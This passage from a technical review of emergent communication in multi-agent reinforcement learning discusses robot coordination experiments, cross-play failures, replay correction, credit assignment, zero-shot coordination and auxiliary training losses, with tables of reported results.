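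Barrett also made some states more common than others. With three states of probability 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, none of 100 runs produced a perfect code. In 37 of them, the agents ended with a success rate of 80 per cent, which a receiver can reach by ignoring the signals and always choosing the act for the most common state.

A larger set of symbols doesn't necessarily help deep networks. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, two agents have to occupy different goals on a grid, and each sends its partner one learned bit per step. When the researchers allowed more symbols, or several per step, only the two smallest settings, a single symbol with two or three possible values, reliably exceeded a 1 per cent success rate. The researchers suggest that the extra messages added noise to an already weak learning signal. The agents still failed to learn when each could see only its partner's goal, which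 made success impossible without communication.

The same researchers compared the learned bit with a message designed to summarise the sender's planned route. On a 10 × 10 grid, agents succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time with the designed message and 30.8 per cent with the learned bit. On a 15 × 15 grid, the rates were 96.5 and 12.2 per cent. But the designed message consisted of eight symbols from an alphabet of eight, or 24 bits, so the comparison cannot show whether the learned sender failed to find a good code or had too few bits for one.

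### Three robot tasks with two bits per message

Chauhan and Bera removed that ambiguity by giving both senders the same four symbols, or two bits per decision. The engineered sender follows a script that assigns one symbol to each possible target, so only the receiver has to learn. The learned sender chooses among four codebook entries, and training passes the receiver's error back to it as in DIAL. Chauhan and Bera trained both setups with PPO for 15 million steps per run and repeated every condition with 25 seeds.

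The experiments used three tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In each task, the sender, but not the receiver, sees which of four possible targets is correct.

- The observer and the vehicle have no physical contact.
- Two robot arms already grip a bar and have to lift it and bring its centre within 7 centimetres of the target. The receiving arm cannot sense the bar or its partner's hand, so it cannot simply follow the bar's movement.
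- Two humanoid robots carry a box by fixed handles, which transmit each one's movements to the other.

The table shows success rates in per cent with 95 per cent confidence intervals. It includes a sender with no limit on its messages.

| Task | Unlimited message | Engineered sender | Learned sender | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer and vehicle | 100.0 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 98.3 ± 1.0 | 0.0 |
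| Two arms and a bar | 98.4 ± 3.2 | 93.6 ± 7.6 | 56.2 ± 12.7 | 49.4 ± 12.4 |
| Two humanoids and a box | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 ± 0.1 |

The humanoids did not need messages because each could feel through the handles where the other was going. The observer and the vehicle needed to communicate, and every channel worked. Comparing the learned messages with the silent vehicle's success rate of zero exaggerates their benefit, because that vehicle had learned to stand still. A scripted vehicle that guesses a sector succeeded 24 per cent of the time, and the success rate with learned messages was 74 percentage points higher.

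With the two arms, the engineered sender raised their success rate by 44 points over silence, while the learned sender raised it by 7, with a margin of error of 16. The learned sender's true advantage could be as large as 20 points, less than half the engineered sender's. Two bits were clearly enough for this task, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the learned sender's 37-point shortfall.

These averages don't show that most pairs of arms either mastered the task or largely failed, both in silence and with a learned channel. Only a few more runs succeeded with the learned channel than in silence. In the middle half of runs, the average success rate was 100 per cent with the engineered sender, 48 per cent with the learned one and 37 per cent in silence.

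The arms may have done worse than the observer and the vehicle because they could sometimes earn the reward without messages. This left them less to gain from learning to listen, as in the example with unequal states. But the grid agents that could see only each other's goals also failed, so making communication necessary is not enough to make agents learn it.

Chauhan and Bera conclude that the value of a channel depends on how strongly the agents are physically coupled. Their results fit this, but the three tasks also differ in the robots' bodies and what the robots have to do. A cleaner test would compare the arms with and without the ability to sense the bar. The simulation makes this possible, but the researchers did not measure arms that could sense the bar.

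### Other ways of training the sender

A weak training method could also explain the arms' results. Chauhan and Bera tested seven methods for learning messages in the vehicle task, including their original learned sender, and all seven succeeded at least 93 per cent of the time. RIAL and the noisy unit with the straight-through estimate each succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the original sender, so the researchers tried both on the arms.

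| Sender in the two-arm task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Engineered | 93.6 ± 7.6% |
| RIAL | 69.1 ± 12.9% |
| Original learned sender | 56.2 ± 12.7% |
| Noisy unit with straight-through | 48.6 ± 11.7% |
| Silence | 49.4 ± 12.4% |

Agents trained with RIAL communicated well enough to beat silence by about 20 points, but they fell 25 points short of the engineered sender. The noisy unit with the straight-through estimate was no better than silence, although Vanneste and colleagues had recommended it because it never failed in their tests. A method's success in one task is evidently a poor guide to whether it will find a protocol in another.

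Chauhan and Bera also tried MAPPO, a version of PPO in which a network with access to all the agents' information estimates how well they are doing. This did not solve the problem either. With 11 seeds, the learned sender reached 53.1 per cent, 45 points below the engineered sender.

### Giving the sender a receiver that already listens

The learned sender could have fallen short because the channel could not represent a good protocol, because training failed to discover one, or because the agents discovered one and then lost it as training continued. Chauhan and Bera separated these possibilities with a warm start. They took the arms' networks from the end of a run with the engineered sender, when the receiver had already learned to act on a two-bit message. They then replaced the engineered sender with a learned one that had not yet been trained, gave it a new codebook, and trained for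 another 15 million steps.

The warm-started arms succeeded 85.7 per cent of the time, compared with 56.2 per cent for those that started from scratch. Of the 25 seeds, 16 did better with the warm start, 2 did worse and 7 did the same. The engineered sender was still 8 points ahead, but this difference was within the margin of error.

The channel can therefore represent a protocol that solves the task, and the protocol survives further training. Chauhan and Bera conclude by elimination that the difficulty is in discovering such a protocol. This matches the joint exploration problem, because the sender can find out which messages help once the receiver responds to them.

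However, the 30-point gain can't be attributed entirely to the listening receiver. The warm-started arms also inherited the skill of moving the bar together and the network that estimates future reward, and they trained for 30 million steps in total instead of 15 million. Chauhan and Bera acknowledge that both advantages inflate the gain, but argue that their conclusion doesn't depend on its size.

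That argument leaves open what the agents have trouble discovering. Arms that start from scratch have to learn to move the bar and communicate at the same time, and they may run out of steps before managing both. The engineered runs show that 15 million steps are enough to learn the movements when the messages are reliable from the start. They don't show how long it takes when the messages are unreliable at first. It would help to test training from scratch for 30 million steps and, separately, a warm start from arms that can move the bar but have never received messages.

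Training time matters because learned channels can improve late. In Chauhan and Bera's runs, the sender used only one of its symbols for about the first 2 million steps. One channel that looked like a failure, at 38 per cent, reached 98 per cent by 13 million steps. The researchers did not test longer training budgets, algorithms outside the PPO family or other simulators, so the results do not establish that reinforcement learning in general cannot find the arms' protocol.

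Calvano and colleagues give theoretical support to the idea that a good listener makes discovery easier. In their model, the sender sees one of 21 evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1, and the receiver must choose an act as close to that number as possible. If a babbling sender happens to send one message slightly more often when the number is 0.9, the receiver immediately shifts its response to that message towards 0.9. The correlation between the message and the number then grows as it does in Lewis's game.

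When the agents' interests coincided, all 1,000 simulated runs escaped from babbling and reached at least 98 per cent of the gain that full information would bring. None reached 100 per cent, because the sender keeps trying random messages, which makes its signals less reliable and leads the receiver to choose acts closer to the middle. The simulation idealises the receiver, which always knows the sender's policy, and the sender stores a separate value for each number and message instead of using a neural network. Still, the result shows that agents get stuck in babbling mainly when the receiver is slow to respond.

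### What the best message would contain

The observer's two-bit code can leave out the goal's exact position because the vehicle can choose a sector without it. Chauhan and Bera's proof about the best message on a limited channel generalises this. If a message distinguishes between situations that make no difference to the receiver's prospects, a message that depends only on what affects those prospects serves the receiver exactly as well and uses less capacity. The original message therefore cannot be optimal when capacity is scarce. The sender needs to convey the receiver's advantage, meaning how much better some actions are than others, and a faithful summary of everything the sender sees may leave this out.

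In one small example that the researchers could solve exactly, communication was worth 0.20 in total. The code that best reproduced the sender's observation lost 0.094 of this compared with the best code of the same size. That is a 47 per cent loss, though the percentage is specific to this example.

A second theorem deals with errors that accumulate over time. Suppose each compressed message adds an error of 0.01 to the receiver's beliefs. If half of the accumulated error disappears at each step, the total never exceeds 0.02. If none of it disappears, the total can reach 0.5 after 50 steps. The reward lost over an episode therefore grows roughly in proportion to the episode's length in the first case, and can grow with the square of the length in the second. Chauhan and Bera confirmed both patterns in small examples.

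These theorems assume finite sets of states and actions, but the simulated robots move continuously. The engineered sender's success is more direct evidence that two bits are enough for the arms.

The researchers then examined what the learned code conveyed in the vehicle task, where it worked. They expected it to follow the direction in which the vehicle needed to steer, which changes as the vehicle moves, instead of the goal's fixed sector. It reflected both about equally. Predictions based on the code were correct 18 percentage points more often for the sector, and 17 points more often for the steering direction, than always guessing the most common answer. The code also contained a little information about distance and elapsed time, but they detected none about whether the vehicle was already pointing the right way. This mixture only partly fits Chauhan and Bera's more specific prediction,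 but they consider it consistent with the theorem, which describes the best possible message and not necessarily the one that training produces.

### Codes that only their own partners understand

Agents that do find a protocol usually find a private one. Cope and McBurney note that any rearrangement of a protocol's symbols is equally likely to appear in another training run. Researchers test for this with cross-play, pairing a sender from one run with a receiver from another.

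Chauhan and Bera did this for all 600 pairings of their 25 observers with vehicles from different runs. Success fell from 98.0 per cent with the original partner to 14.4 per cent with a new one. The scripted vehicle managed 24 per cent, so a stranger's messages were worse than none. The result is also lower than expected if every observer had learned one of the 24 perfect codes for the four sectors, since two such codes chosen at random agree on one sector in four on average.

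If the codes differed only in their symbols, a translation table would fix the problem. A third theorem gives conditions under which all optimal protocols differ only in this way, although the table may have to change with circumstances that both agents know about. The conditions are that the message budget is tight, the tasks are varied enough, and no two ways of grouping situations are equally good. The last condition matters in a small example, where the optimal protocols were translations of one another with two or four symbols, but with three they fell into two groups that no table could connect.

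Translation mostly failed for the trained agents. The best single table for each pair recovered 17 per cent of the lost performance, and tables that varied with the context recovered 15 per cent. Even a control with shuffled data recovered 9 per cent. Chauhan and Bera estimate that at least 77 per cent of the loss remains after the best translation they could build.

The context-dependent tables did worse partly because the researchers had too little data to fit them. Episodes end when the vehicle reaches the goal, so two of the four contexts averaged only about nine and two steps per pair. Chauhan and Bera therefore don't regard the failure as evidence against the theorem, which concerns optimal protocols and was checked exactly in small examples. Still, the failure of the single table suggests that the runs produced codes that differed in content as well as symbols, perhaps because each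 mixed sector and steering direction differently.

*Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023) found similar problems in cross-play between agents from different seeds and different training methods. Pairs trained by different methods did particularly badly. One method produced codes that carried over better between seeds, but its results were still far from optimal.

Even partners that trained together may not share a code in the ordinary sense. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), pairs of agents earned the maximum reward even though they interpreted signals differently about half the time on average. In those cases, the sender would have acted differently from its partner if it had received its own signal. Each agent had adapted to the other's habits well enough to succeed, but such pairs could not adapt when a third agent joined them.

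## What makes training unstable and expensive

While one agent learns, its teammates are learning too, so the task it faces keeps changing. Researchers call this non-stationarity. It slows training and can undo progress, so learning a protocol takes more training steps, more random seeds and therefore more compute.

### A partner that keeps changing

Suppose two agents are in state s and agent 1 chooses action a₁. The probability that the next state is s′ also depends on agent 2:

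P(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | o₂) × T(s, (a₁, a₂), s′)

The sum runs over agent 2's possible actions a₂, and o₂ is what agent 2 observes in state s. The task's transition probabilities, T, stay the same throughout training, but P changes whenever training changes π₂. The proof that Q-learning converges assumes fixed probabilities, so it no longer applies. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, point out that a learner that knows both actions avoids this problem, because the probability of s′ given s, a₁ and a₂ is T, whatever the agents' policies are.

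Messages don't affect T, but they change what the receiver observes. Suppose the aerial observer sends the message 01 in 90 per cent of cases when the goal is in the east, in 10 per cent when it is in the south, and never otherwise. The sectors are equally common, so the goal is in the east nine times in ten when 01 is sent, and the vehicle's Q-value for driving east after 01 settles near 0.9 (ignoring step costs and discounting). If an update to the observer then swaps the two percentages, the true value of driving east after 01 drops to 0.1, although the environment hasn't changed.

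The vehicle learns that the code has changed only when its attempts fail. If each attempt moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the result, it will drive east after 01 about seven more times before the estimate falls below 0.5. Until then, the observer gets little reward for using the new code, even though it is as good as the old one, and may drift back to the old code.

### Old messages in an outdated code

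Experience replay has the same problem, so Foerster and colleagues turned it off for RIAL. Without replay, however, the agents can't reuse old data and need more new steps in the environment.

Ahilan and Dayan (2020), in *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication*, kept the replay buffer, which stores past steps for training to sample from, and corrected its contents. Their buffer could hold 10 million steps, while a typical run lasted 1 million (40,000 episodes of 25 steps). The buffer therefore discarded nothing, and at the end of training it still contained messages the speakers had sent at the start, when they were untrained.

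Applied to the observer and the vehicle, their correction works like this:

1. The algorithm draws a stored step. The observer saw that the goal was in the east and sent 01, and the vehicle drove east and found it.
2. It feeds the stored observation to the observer's current network, which now sends 10 for east.
3. It passes the new message through a model of the channel, including any noise or lost messages.
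4. It replaces the old message in the vehicle's record and leaves the vehicle's action and the reward as they were.

The vehicle then learns that driving east after receiving 10 earns a reward, which is true under the current code. From the uncorrected record, it would have learned that driving east after 01 earns a reward. Relabeling the message works because a message affects only what the receiver observes. The algorithm couldn't relabel a physical action this way, since a different action might have led to a different state.

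Ahilan and Dayan tested the correction with 20 seeds per method. In the main task, a speaker sees which of five coloured landmarks is the target, and a listener has to go there. Without the correction, the agents' rewards corresponded to reliably reaching only four of the five landmarks. With it, they reached all five more often, and individual runs often jumped from the four-target level to the five-target one. Ahilan and Dayan suggest that the correction let the listener adapt quickly when the speaker found a better message, before the speaker unlearned it. They also tested a remedy from earlier work, telling the learner when each stored step took place, but it didn't help.

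When speakers form a chain, their messages need to be relabelled in order. In another task, each of three speakers knows one colour that is not the target, and only the last speaker can reach the listener. Relabelling every message once barely helped, because the second speaker's new message still depended on the first speaker's old one. Relabelling them from the start of the chain to the end made learning much faster and raised the final reward.

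The correction also has to describe the channel accurately. When a quarter of messages were lost, a version that ignored the losses ended up performing about as well as no correction. Ahilan and Dayan report that relabelling adds little computation, but it requires access to the sender's network and stored observations. They tested only agents without memory. Agents with memory may signal an action before taking it, so a relabelled message could describe an action the sender never took.

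### Noise from teammates' choices

When a team shares one reward, an agent can make the right choice and still receive a low reward because a teammate made the wrong one. The credit assignment problem is the difficulty of working out which agent deserves the credit or blame. It makes each agent's gradient estimate noisy, since the estimate varies with everyone else's choices.

Lowe and colleagues illustrate this with N agents that each pick 0 or 1. Agent i picks 1 with probability θᵢ, which starts at 0.5, and the team's reward is 1 if every agent picks 1 and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is the product of all the θs, so the true gradient for each agent is the product of the other agents' θs, initially 0.5ᴺ⁻¹. This is positive, so every agent should pick 1 more often.

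The score-function estimate from a single game is the reward R times a factor that is +2 if the agent picked 1 and −2 if it picked 0. If all the agents picked 1, every agent's estimate is 2, which points the right way. In every other game R is 0, so the estimate is 0 and nobody learns anything. The chance of a useful estimate is therefore 0.5ᴺ. (The published proof leaves out the factor of 2, which makes no difference to this result.)

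| Agents | Chance that one game gives a useful estimate | Games needed on average | Gradient divided by the estimate's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 4 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 32 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,024 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1,048,576 | 0.001 |

The variance of the estimate actually falls as the team grows, but the gradient shrinks faster, so the noise increasingly drowns it out.

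The example depends on strong assumptions. The agents choose independently, know nothing about the state and start at exactly 0.5, and there is no reward for partial success. Each estimate also comes from a single game and uses no baseline. Subtracting a baseline such as the average reward would make failed games informative. With ten agents, about 38 per cent of estimates would then point in the right direction, but nearly all of those would be about a thousandth as large as the estimate from a success.

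Lowe and colleagues state their result for a team that earns a reward of 1 whenever all agents choose alike, but their proof uses the rule above, which does not reward all zeros. If it did, the true gradient at a probability of 0.5 would be zero, so no gradient estimate could point in the right direction.

Lowe and colleagues' remedy, MADDPG, gives each agent a centralised critic, a second network that estimates the return from all the agents' observations and actions. The agent's policy learns from this estimate. Because the critic's input includes the teammates' actions, those actions no longer show up as unexplained noise.

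In a version of the landmark task with three landmarks, MADDPG agents reached the target in 84.0 per cent of episodes after 25,000 episodes of training. The rate was 32.0 per cent for DDPG, the same algorithm without centralised critics, and 13.6 to 24.8 per cent for four other standard methods. With the standard methods, the listener typically learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks.

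Amato notes that few people still use MADDPG itself, but that its centralised critic has become common. However, the critic's input grows with every agent added. Ahilan and Dayan's uncorrected agents already had centralised critics when they stalled at four landmarks out of five, and a centralised critic did not help the two robot arms in Chauhan and Bera's experiments discover a protocol.

A critic cannot learn from actions that the agents never try. Wang and colleagues tested how often their navigator, which chose the same corridor whatever message it received, would enter the other corridor by chance. With roughly the amount of random movement used in training, it did so in none of 128 episodes, and nearly doubling that amount still produced none. It entered the other corridor only when its movements were so random that it could no longer do the task. Training therefore produced no data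 showing that the message should affect the choice of corridor, and more of the same training would hardly have helped.

### Steps, seeds and settings

The compute needed for training is a product of several numbers. Chauhan and Bera, for example, used 25 seeds with 15 million steps per run, or 375 million steps for one condition. The table extends the calculation to the case where a designer tries ten settings, such as different learning rates, on two agents that exchange two rounds of messages per step.

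| Factor | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per run | 15 million | 15 million steps |
| Seeds | 25 | 375 million steps |
| Settings tried | 10 | 3.75 billion steps |
| Agents | 2 | 7.5 billion network evaluations |
| Message rounds per step | 2 | 15 billion network evaluations |

This excludes computing gradients and running the simulator. Attention adds computation that grows with the square of the team's size, because every agent compares its query with every signature.

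The conditions that Chauhan and Bera report total about 8 billion steps. Each step covers 25 milliseconds of simulated time, so a single run equals more than four days of continuous robot operation, and the whole study equals more than six years. Training on this scale is practical only in simulation.

Designers could save training steps by using fewer seeds, but they would risk misjudging a method. Chauhan and Bera estimated that a warm start helped the arms by 37 percentage points after 12 seeds, 27 after 16 and 30 after 25. Averages shift like this when most runs either succeed or largely fail.

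In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on Yokai, a benchmark for cooperation with unfamiliar partners. One seed took up to 9 hours on an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre graphics processor. They trained 22 variants of one algorithm with 8 seeds each, and at 9 hours per seed, the resulting 176 policies would take 66 days to train on a single A40. Half of the variants played too poorly to be worth comparing. Yokai wasn't designed to test learned message channels, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much compute it takes to train such a channel.

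Running a trained team takes far less computation than training it. A trip by the observer and the vehicle lasts at most 160 steps, so one training run uses as many steps as 93,750 full-length trips. Trained agents also need no critic, replay buffer or gradients. They only have to evaluate their networks and send messages.

Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *SANEmerg*, a paper on protocols for AI agents in mobile networks, that most AI-based communication systems need separate training for every task and deployment, and that their designers often ignore this overhead when reporting how well the trained system performs. Xiao and colleagues' own system reduced bandwidth by 46 per cent and computational overhead by 52 per cent compared with existing methods. Bandwidth is saved on every message, so the savings matter most for a team that runs for a long time without retraining.

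### Paying again for each new partner

Chauhan and Bera's cross-play results showed that agents may need retraining when their partners change. Chen and colleagues consider learned protocols brittle more generally, because training ties them to one environment, one reward and one set of agents.

If ten companies each built an agent and every pair had to train together, the 45 pairs would need 675 million steps for one seed, at 15 million steps per pair. An eleventh company would add ten more pairs. Each agent would also have to remember a different code for every partner.

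Zero-shot coordination is meant to avoid this. The designers agree on a training method, train their agents separately, and expect them to work together the first time they meet. The agents can't exchange data or adjust to one another beforehand, so the method has to lead them to compatible behaviour.

### Other-play

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) starts with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together, which is known as self-play, settle on one of the nine and get 1. But a separately trained partner has probably settled on another, so two strangers match one time in nine and get 0.11 on average. They would do better to pull the 0.9 lever, since it is the only one both can identify without prior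 agreement.

Other-play trains agents to find such choices. It requires a list of the task's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling states, observations and actions that leave the task unchanged. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected return when policies π₁ and π₂ play together, while other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ. The training program gives each agent a differently relabelled version of the task in every episode, so no agent can rely on an arbitrary convention.

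Hu and colleagues tested this on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. The colours are interchangeable, so the program shuffled them separately for each player. The table shows average scores, out of a maximum of 25, for 12 agents per method. Some agents also learned to predict whether their own cards were playable.

| Training method | With training partner | With separately trained partner |
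|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play, which shuffles colours, greatly improved agents' scores with new partners and barely lowered their scores with the partners they had trained with. Card prediction alone improved scores with new partners slightly more, so shuffling colours isn't the only way to discourage private conventions.

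Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The sample is small, but the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on 3.

Other-play also seems robust to differences in how it is programmed. Wolski and colleagues compared the 11 variants that passed their quality threshold. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners trained with the same variant but a different random seed, and 4.85 with partners trained with other variants. The researchers tested only one game and one underlying algorithm.

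Hanabi's hints help the agents because they already have meanings. A hint about blue cards, for example, points to the blue cards. Learning to communicate is much harder when the symbols mean nothing at first. If the observer sends the vehicle a single symbol and the program relabels the four symbols at random in every episode, the symbol gives the vehicle no information. Other-play can then do no better than guessing, which succeeds one time in four.

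In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) looked for conditions in which separately trained agents can agree on a code. A sender communicates one of five goals by choosing one of 17 actions. The researchers varied whether the actions used different amounts of energy and whether some goals were more common than others. The table shows the probability receivers gave to the correct goal when paired with senders they had not trained with.

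| | Goals equally common | Some goals more common |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common goal | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Free messages | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Costly messages | 0.20 | 0.93 |

When actions carry different penalties and some goals are more common than others, there is a single best code, which matches the action with the smallest penalty to the most common goal, the next smallest to the second most common, and so on. Both conditions are needed because the penalties rank only the actions and the frequencies rank only the goals.

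Costs and unequal goals aren't enough for agents to communicate with new partners without a suitable training method. On the same task, agents trained with ordinary self-play scored 0.95 with their training partners but 0.24 with new ones, because several actions cost the same and each pair chose among them differently. *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020) reports a similar failure. Its agents communicated almost perfectly with their training partners, but none could immediately communicate with others, even when messages had costs and some meanings were more common than others.

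Other-play also requires the symmetries as input, and finding them all is computationally intractable in general. Bullard and colleagues instead trained several pairs of agents, worked out which relabellings turned one pair's code into another's, and used those relabellings to train a new set. This matched other-play given the correct symmetries. But each repetition requires training another set of agents, and poorly trained agents can produce false symmetries.

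### Training in populations

Another approach is to train each agent with many partners. A sender that meets a different receiver in every episode gains little from a code that only one receiver understands.

In *Successful Misunderstandings*, pairs of agents often succeeded while interpreting signals differently, but agents in groups of three mostly came to interpret them the same way. After 5,000 episodes, only 6 per cent of the groups' successes involved differing interpretations. When a fourth agent joined, the group returned to nearly optimal rewards.

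Separately trained groups can still end up with different codes. Two populations that each learned one of the 24 perfect codes for the four sectors would have a 1 in 24 chance of learning the same one. Hu and colleagues trained two populations of four Hanabi agents, which averaged about 23.5 points within their own population and 20.1 across the two. The populations used colour hints in very different ways, but they scored well together mainly because they seldom gave such hints.

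The evidence on population size is mixed. *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) found that agents that communicate by sketching understood separately trained groups better when the populations were larger. Sketches can resemble what they depict, which may give agents trained apart a common starting point that arbitrary symbols lack. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022) reviews work in which larger populations did not systematically improve generalisation or make the language easier for new agents to learn. In one study it covers, larger populations developed more structured languages only when their agents learned at different speeds.

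Larger populations also need more training. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) points out that if each interaction involves two of N agents, any one agent takes part with probability 2/N. To give every agent 100,000 interactions, a population of 10 needs 500,000 in total, and a population of 1,000 needs 50 million. Even then, a useful convention takes longer to spread through the larger group.

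Imitation can help agents share conventions, but it can also reduce their success. In the same paper, moderate imitation raised a measure of shared conventions from 68 to 83 per cent, while success fell only from 98.6 to 97.4 per cent. The strongest imitation raised the measure to 87 per cent, but success fell to 89 per cent. These agents could both send and receive messages; among agents limited to one role, the measure never exceeded 34 per cent.

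### Where training is cheap

Small tasks avoid most of these problems. Bullard and colleagues trained networks with no hidden layers for at most 10,000 iterations. They calculated the exact gradient and passed it from the receiver back to the sender, which eliminated sampling noise. Agents also learned the three-prisoner switch riddle with little training, especially when they shared weights and had a differentiable channel.

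Short episodes help even without such a channel. Lowe and colleagues found that agents trained with standard policy gradient methods could learn to communicate when the listener only had to name what the speaker had seen, in a single step, but failed when the listener had to travel to a landmark. A wrong name must come from the message or its interpretation, but a listener that has to travel can also fail because it hasn't yet learned to move.

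## Training aids that make communication easier to learn

Agents that have not yet found a protocol get almost no learning signal from the task's reward. A training aid gives them another signal, usually by adding a term to the training loss:

L = L_RL + κ × L_aid

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. L_aid is low when the messages, or the agents' responses to them, have some desirable property. The weight κ sets how much that property counts. Designers can also change where training starts, as Chauhan and Bera did with their warm start, or supervise the messages with human language.

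### Encouraging signalling and listening

Eccles and colleagues designed one term for the sender and one for the receiver, to address the problem that neither learns while the other ignores the channel. The sender's term is based on the mutual information between its message m and its history x of observations, actions and received messages:

I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. H(m) is high when the sender uses all its symbols equally often, and H(m | x) is low when the situation determines the symbol. For an observer with four equally likely sectors, a perfect code gives 2 − 0 = 2 bits. Random symbols give 2 − 2 = 0 bits, and a constant symbol also gives 0 − 0 = 0 bits.

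Maximising this quantity directly led to poor solutions. Eccles and colleagues suspect that this is because its gradient becomes infinite when the sender is fully deterministic, and because a sender can't move from one near-deterministic code to another without becoming more random on the way. They therefore gave H(m | x) a target:

L_signal = −λH(m) + (H(m | x) − H_target)²

The target is typically half the maximum entropy, or 1 bit for the observer. The observer meets this target if it sends the right symbol 81 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. Any further improvement has to come from the task's reward.

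The receiver's term compares its action probabilities with and without messages:

L_listen = −Σₐ |π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′)|

Here x is the receiver's history, x′ is the same history without the messages, and π̄ is a learned prediction of what the receiver does on average when the messages are unknown. Suppose π̄ gives each direction probability 0.25, but after the message 01 the vehicle drives east with probability 0.85 and in each other direction with probability 0.05. The sum is 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.2, while a vehicle that ignores messages scores 0.

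A vehicle that drives west whenever the message means east would also score 1.2. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that most policies satisfying these terms earn little reward. The terms only have to get one agent to use the channel, so that the other has something to learn from.

The table shows results for 50 runs per setting in the two tasks where plain learners had mostly failed. A digit-summing run counts as successful if its average reward exceeds 0.2, twice the average from guessing. A treasure-hunt run counts as successful if it beats the best of 50 runs without communication.

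| Extra terms | Digit sum: successful runs | Treasure hunt: successful runs | Treasure hunt: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

Eccles and colleagues also tracked how much each agent in the digit task could gain by making the best use of the channel while its partner stayed the same. The listener's potential gain rose before the speaker's with the signalling term, but after it with the listening term. This supports the idea that each term works by giving the other agent a reason to learn.

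In a typical treasure-hunt run with both terms, the finder reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost of four tunnels. When it sent its clearest symbol, the treasure was there about 75 per cent of the time. The collector acted on this symbol, reaching the tunnel in 36 steps on average when the researchers sent it constantly, compared with 101 under the finder's own messages.

### Rewarding influence

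Jaques and colleagues (2019) proposed rewarding the sender for messages that change what the receiver does. In the notation above, the sender's reward becomes

r′ = r + β × D(π(a | x) ‖ π̄(a | x′))

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the messages make no difference to the receiver's action probabilities. This turns the causal influence of communication, described earlier as a measure of listening, into a reward for the sender.

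Eccles and colleagues found that agents trained with this reward did no better than agents trained without it. None of 50 digit-summing runs succeeded with it, and it did not significantly improve results in the treasure hunt. They point out that the most influential message need not depend on what the sender sees. If the vehicle reacts most strongly to 01, the observer earns the most reward by always sending 01, and the vehicle learns nothing about the goal. Both tests were fully cooperative, whereas *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* notes that Jaques and colleagues concentrated on agents whose interests partly conflict.

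### Describing what the sender sees

Another way to break the deadlock is to train the sender without using the reward at all. Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, trained each agent to compress its observation into a message from which a second network, the decoder, can rebuild it:

L_rec = ‖φ(o) − φ̂(m)‖²

Here φ(o) is a vector of 128 features that the agent's image encoder computes from its observation, and φ̂(m) is the decoder's reconstruction from the message. Only the receiver's side has to learn from reward. Its task is easier because the messages depend on the sender's surroundings from early in training.

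Lin and colleagues tested this in three games with 10 seeds per method. In the photo game, two agents have five steps to tell each other which of ten classes their photographs belong to. In the door game, two agents earn a reward of 1 if the red door opens before the blue one. In the search game, three agents try to find the same goal on a grid in as few steps as possible.

| Training of messages | Photo game: reward | Door game: reward | Search game: steps |
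|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.08 | 0.12 | 169 |
| Reward only | 0.10 | 0.17 | 185 |
| Reward with signalling and listening terms | 0.14 | 0.73 | 158 |
| Reconstruction | 0.35 | 0.98 | 104 |

The signalling and listening terms helped greatly in the door game, but in the photo game, agents trained with them performed close to chance. Lin and colleagues report that these terms needed a lot of tuning for each task.

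The researchers also tried training a message policy by reward on top of the reconstruction code. This lowered performance in the photo and door games and made little difference in the search game. They suspect that the two objectives conflict. The reward was apparently too noisy to improve a code that already worked.

### The cost of describing everything

A message that describes the whole observation may use some of its capacity for details the receiver doesn't need. Suppose an observer sees two independent numbers. One is −1 or 1 and shows which side the goal is on, and the other is −3 or 3 and shows how bright the ground is. Each number is equally likely to take either of its values, and the message has one bit.

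| What the bit reports | Remaining squared error | Receiver finds the right side |
|---|---|---|
| The goal's side | 9 | 100% |
| Brightness | 1 | 50% |

If the decoder doesn't know a number, its best estimate is 0, which leaves a squared error of 1 for the side or 9 for the brightness. Reconstruction therefore favours reporting the brightness, which is useless to the receiver. The example is artificial, but Chauhan and Bera found the same problem in the small case they solved exactly.

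Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when agents have to be selective. The method reduces the problem somewhat by reconstructing features instead of raw pixels. The sender's own policy uses the same features, so training may already have removed some irrelevant detail from them. But the receiver may need different information from what the sender needs for its own actions.

### Bringing agents' messages into line

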